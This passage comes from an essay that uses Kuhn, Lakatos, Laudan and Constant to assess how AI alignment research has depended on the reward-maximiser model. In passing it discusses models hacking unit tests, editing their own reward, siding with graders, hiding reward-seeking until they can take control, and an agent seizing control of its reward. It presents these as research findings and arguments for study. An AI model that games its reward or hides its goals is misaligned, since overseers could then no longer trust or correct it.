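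Critics can appear late, however. Theorists were deriving wireheading from ideal agents by 2011, and Turner's essay appeared in 2022, so the model might have confined researchers in between. That period is shorter if we count the 2019 paper on learned optimisers, which already distinguished an agent's goal from the reward used in training. Van Merwijk, who co-wrote the paper, insists that he and his colleagues always understood how reward works, and a commenter remembers similar remarks since 2016. These recollections would shorten the period further, but they come from people with a stake in the argument, so the 2019 paper is firmer evidence.

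The philosopher Larry Laudan and several colleagues restated Kuhn's claims as theses that historians could check. One is that when a field's guiding assumptions run into difficulties, scientists blame their own skill. Turner instead decided that the assumption behind his theorems was wrong, although his proofs were sound. Another thesis is that guiding assumptions begin to lose influence when a few scientists sense that they no longer work properly. This fits Turner much better, but it would also fit almost any change of mind in the history of science.

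Turner's doubts also meet Masterman's test for a true anomaly. She held that one arises when people push a paradigm too far, and that a novelty from outside the paradigm does not count. Turner began his work on side effects with a problem that looked soluble, and by following it he came to think that almost any objective would lead a strong maximiser to catastrophe. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about reward hacking similarly gives anyone who hopes to solve the problem by writing a nearly correct reward a reason to wonder whether the problem is well posed. Emergent misalignment fails the test. It came from outside the paradigm, since the model in the experiment had learned by imitation.

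### Can the two sides understand each other?

Kuhn thought that people on opposite sides of a scientific revolution often fail to understand one another. He called this incommensurability, meaning the lack of a common measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two sides may disagree about what they observe, what their terms mean, what counts as good research and what the research is for. For example, Newton and Einstein both wrote about mass, but Newton's mass is fixed and relativistic mass depends on speed. Kuhn concluded that nobody can derive Newton's theory from Einstein's simply by considering low speeds, because "mass" refers to different things in the two theories.

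Alignment researchers often have trouble with terms. Järviniemi counted a model's hacking of unit tests as reward-seeking, while Turner counted it as specification gaming. They agreed about what the model had done, and each could have restated his view in the other's vocabulary. In his postscript, Kuhn suggested treating opponents in such disputes as members of different language communities who have to translate, which alignment researchers do fairly well, though slowly.

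They also agree on many of the experiments that would count as tests. Turner said in advance what kind of system would prove him wrong, and people who disagreed with him could try to build one. Sohl-Dickstein's critics applied other measures to his team's data. After 1759, by contrast, electricians disagreed about whether electricity was one fluid or two. They soon decided that no experiment could tell the theories apart, and carried on with whichever they preferred. Researchers who measure the grader gap are trying to find an experiment that can tell rival theories apart.

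The disagreement closest to incommensurability is over whether today's systems are evidence at all. If an agent would hide its interest in reward until it could take control, an observer could learn very little from its good behaviour beforehand. Sohl-Dickstein trusts measured trends more than thought experiments about such agents. The two sides differ over standards, and no single experiment will resolve that. But both can say exactly what they disagree about, which makes this an ordinary disagreement about evidence.

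None of this counts heavily against the thesis. Nearly all of Kuhn's early critics rejected incommensurability, even for physics. One of their objections was that Kuhn undermined his own claim by explaining Aristotle's ideas so clearly to modern readers. A shared model could lead researchers to choose similar problems even if they understood their opponents perfectly.

### New systems instead of a crisis

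Kuhn expected paradigms to change after a crisis, but alignment researchers mostly changed topics when developers built new kinds of AI system. They wrote about games and imaginary robots when those were the available examples, and later about language models and coding agents. Dragan, for example, stopped worrying about the house of cards because of language models, without any crisis in the theory of side effects.

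Kuhn's postscript partly accounts for the effect of language models on alignment research. He wrote there that crises usually, but not always, precede revolutions, and that a crisis can begin outside the community that suffers it. For example, an instrument like the electron microscope may come from one specialty and upset another. Language models came largely from people who were not working on alignment, and they upset some of the field's assumptions.

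Language models gave alignment researchers a new kind of thing to study, whereas the microscope showed biologists more of the cells they were already studying. Kuhn's examples mostly concern parts of nature that stay the same while theories about them change, but AI developers replace their systems every few months. A theory that was right about AIXI or a game-playing program may be wrong about a chatbot, so a researcher can accept the newer theory without deciding that earlier researchers were mistaken. This is also why topics have accumulated. Researchers still study reward hacking as well as emergent misalignment, and some experiments cover both.

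### A picture that is partly true

AI developers know that they train many of their systems on reward because they write the reward functions themselves, whereas Boyle had to infer that matter consists of corpuscles and could have been entirely wrong. Some of researchers' interest in reward is therefore just interest in how the systems work. Kuhn's account is needed only to explain what researchers assumed beyond the facts about training, above all that the trained system would want the reward.

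Researchers can share the facts and the mathematics while disagreeing about the assumption. Kuhn's postscript gives a parallel from chemistry. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists used tools they had come to share through John Dalton's atomic theory, such as the rule that elements combine in constant proportions, but they still disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist. Kuhn did not regard this as a counterexample, because a community needs to agree only on what its work requires. Similarly, alignment researchers who write down a reward function and calculate returns need not agree about what goes on inside the network.

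The model of a reward-maximising agent can also become more accurate. In the o3 run, the system sided with its grader more often as reinforcement learning continued, so a company that does more of this training may get something closer to a reward-maximiser. Turner suggested that language models might also pick up reward-seeking from text about AI, whereas Boyle's beliefs about corpuscles had no effect on corpuscles.

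Kuhn's most radical claim was that scientists with different paradigms in some sense live in different worlds, though he never managed to say exactly what that sense was. In alignment, a widely held belief about AI could change the world in an ordinary causal sense, by changing the systems that researchers later test. If researchers found reward-seeking in a model trained on many predictions of it, they would have trouble telling whether the predictions had been right all along or had helped cause the behaviour.

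### The jet engine and failures that have not happened

An anomaly in Kuhn's sense is a result that somebody has already obtained. Much of alignment research concerns systems that nobody has built, so the history of engineering is a closer parallel. The historian Edward Constant described one example in his 1980 book on the origins of the turbojet. In the 1920s, piston engines with propellers worked well and were still improving. But according to aerodynamic theory, a streamlined aircraft could fly at close to the speed of sound, and a propeller would work badly at such speeds because the flow over its tips would become supersonic. Frank Whittle filed his first patent for a jet engine in 1930, and by the late 1930s six teams in Germany, Britain and Hungary were developing one.

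Engineers face what Constant called a presumptive anomaly when nothing has gone wrong yet, but scientific theory indicates that a working technology will fail under future conditions or that a radically different one would do much better. The prediction in the 2016 list that reward hacking would become more common was of this kind, and so is Cohen's argument that an advanced agent would seize control of its reward.

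The parallel with Whittle shows that alignment researchers had to depend on a model to some extent. Anyone who studies a machine that does not exist has to reason from some picture of it, and in 2011 a reward-maximising agent was one of the few pictures precise enough to use. But alignment researchers were worse off than Whittle, because he could rely on theories of airflow that other people had tested in wind tunnels and on existing machines, while the theory of ideal agents had not been tested this way.

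Whittle could also settle the matter by building an engine that worked. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment researchers have to show that something will not happen, and that they cannot ethically test a dangerous system to failure. He compares this with commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing alone could not establish such a rate. After n independent hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n per hour, so confirming the target would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years of flying. Aviation engineers therefore combine tests with knowledge of how parts fail. Navaie uses the figure only as an analogy, because alignment lacks the records of past failures and the well-defined failure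 modes that would make a specific number meaningful.

He adds that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might do. If he is right, the largest problem in alignment is not a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because nobody can assume it has a solution. Researchers can still turn parts of it into puzzles, as they did with impact penalties, but solving those parts does not guarantee that a whole system is safe.

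Navaie also ran a pilot count of how often alignment researchers check one another's claims. None of the ten papers sampled cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. One person coded the papers, and with so small a sample the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent. If a larger sample gives the same result, alignment researchers do little of the careful re-measurement that Kuhn thought occupied many scientists for much of their careers. Other teams have followed up the best-known results, though, by repeating the CoinRun experiment, extending the work on emergent misalignment and reanalysing the data on inconsistent failures.

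### Research programmes and research traditions

In the same collection as Masterman's essay, Imre Lakatos offered an alternative that keeps Kuhn's interest in how scientists choose problems but allows more competition. He thought scientists work within research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters decide not to give up, and a protective belt of further assumptions that they adjust when results go wrong. It also has a positive heuristic, a rough plan for which problems to take up and in what order.

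His example is Newton's work on the planets. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, moving around a fixed sun. His own third law of motion ruled this out, so he let the sun and planet move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave them size, let them spin, and allowed them to pull on one another. Problems in the theory drove the early steps, and Newton turned seriously to the observations only later.

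Turner's work on side effects followed much the same pattern. Each definition of an impact penalty had a flaw that people could find by reasoning, without seeing a robot cause damage, and the flaw suggested the next definition. Probably the best description of what the weak thesis gets right is that the reward-maximiser model gave researchers an order of work as well as a first problem.

Lakatos also explained how to judge repairs. A programme is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only patch up failures. When a formula in Niels Bohr's theory of molecular spectra failed, Bohr's followers replaced the term m² with m(m + 1). The new formula fitted the data but had no other justification. The suggestion that trained agents have goals of their own did better, because it led researchers to expect the CoinRun result. Redwood Research's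 expectation that developers will notice pure reward-seekers before influence-seekers is also a new prediction, but nobody has yet confirmed it. If an agent may conceal its interest in reward for as long as necessary, the repair predicts little that anyone can check.

The same test applies to the persona account. Unless someone can use it to make a prediction, its explanation of why only some reward hacks lead to broad misalignment resembles Bohr's m(m + 1), which was chosen to fit results already known.

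Lakatos thought people should give a research programme time. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's was measured at about 35.5, and for decades Prout's supporters blamed impure samples. In the early twentieth century Ernest Rutherford's school realised that two pure elements can behave identically in every chemical reaction, which meant the chemists' "pure" chlorine was a mixture. The idea that training makes systems want reward has made a smaller recovery. It looked weak when a model edited its reward in only a handful of trials, and stronger after the grader gap grew during o3's training. Turner's later account of how models learn to think about graders also explains that growth, so the growth lends some support to his side too.

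Lakatos is difficult to apply here because it is unclear what the hard core was. The claim that capable systems pursue some goal consistently fits the history better than the claim that trained systems want reward, which many researchers abandoned or never held. On this reading, reward was only part of the protective belt, and researchers replaced it without much trouble. The study of inconsistent failures was then the most direct attack on the core, although critics of that work answered mainly with technical objections that were often right.

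In Lakatos's view, Kuhn's normal science is just a research programme that has gained a monopoly, which rarely happens and never lasts long. The reward-maximiser model did not have a monopoly on alignment research in any period the six cases cover.

Laudan proposed the looser idea of a research tradition, a set of general assumptions about what a subject contains and how to study it. Unlike a hard core, these assumptions can change gradually. Several traditions usually exist together, and a scientist may pursue one because it looks promising without accepting that it is true. His account allows for researchers who worked out what a reward-maximiser would do without believing that training produces one. It also suits Anthropic's experiment on reward hacks, which makes most sense when explained by both reward and personas.

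Laudan's account fits the cases best, but it rules out very little, because in almost any history loose groups of people change their assumptions gradually and borrow from one another. Lakatos's account is more useful for judging whether a change was an improvement. Neither account gives much support to the strong thesis, because people who can pursue two traditions at once, or move to a rival programme, can usually ask the other side's questions.

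### What commitment makes possible

Kuhn defends a narrow focus with an example from the history of electricity. In *The Route to Normal Science*, he quotes Francis Bacon: "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." Once electricians accepted Franklin's theory, they could stop arguing about first principles. They studied fewer effects in much more detail and designed special equipment for them. Kuhn thought that a group committed to a paradigm solves problems its members could scarcely have imagined otherwise, and that at least part of what it achieves is permanent.

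The history of alignment gives some support to Bacon's remark, quoted by Kuhn, that truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion. The reward-maximiser model was precise enough for experiments to show where it was wrong. In CoinRun, an agent trained with a reward for reaching a coin ran past the coin to the end of the level once the coin had been moved. The idea that language models simulate characters was arguably closer to the truth about chatbots, but for several years it was too vague for anyone to learn much from testing it.

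Kuhn's defence of commitment also relies on scientists noticing when a paradigm stops working. Researchers studying electricity who noticed late lost years of work at worst, but in alignment the first clear sign that a model of AI has failed might be a serious accident. A researcher who agrees with Kuhn about commitment therefore has an extra reason to want other people committed to different models.

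Kuhn's argument only partly supports having different groups work with different models. Research gains depth when a group works on one set of problems for years, and different groups could do that with different models. But Kuhn also thought that physics gained from ending the debate between schools, and he rejected the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's call for many competing theories because a good theoretical framework is so hard to develop. Lakatos believed that science does better the sooner competition starts. For a field that exists to prevent harm, Lakatos has the better case, provided each competing group is large enough to make progress.

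### Showing that others could have seen it

To prove that a model kept researchers from noticing a failure, one must show both that they missed it and that someone without the model could have seen it with the systems and methods of the time. Kuhn could do this for electrical induction, because electricians had seen the effect and dismissed it.

Hindsight makes such cases look more common than they are. Lightman and Gingerich (1992) argued in *When do anomalies begin?* that scientists recognise certain anomalies only after a new framework has explained them. Until then, people take the facts for granted or ignore them. For example, physicists had long known that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on, but few thought this needed explaining until Einstein built a theory on it. Someone who rereads old AI experiments with the persona account in mind will probably find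 hints of emergent misalignment. These hints would not show that the reward-maximiser model had kept researchers from noticing anything, because they might have meant nothing to anyone before the persona account.

A better test is to compare alignment researchers with people who never held the model. For emergent misalignment, this comparison counts against the strong thesis. Many machine-learning engineers with no interest in wireheading had fine-tuned language models on narrow sets of examples, but there is no sign that they had identified the effect before Evans's team reported it. The result for goal misgeneralisation is mixed, because each group saw part of the problem. Outsiders had found classifiers that relied on the wrong feature, and alignment researchers had been discussing agents with the wrong goal since at least 2016.

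Social feedback is the best evidence for the thesis, because the outsiders who studied predictive policing needed only a simple program. Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of believing that AI systems maximise reward, since those outsiders also differed from alignment researchers in training, funding and reasons for caring about the subject.
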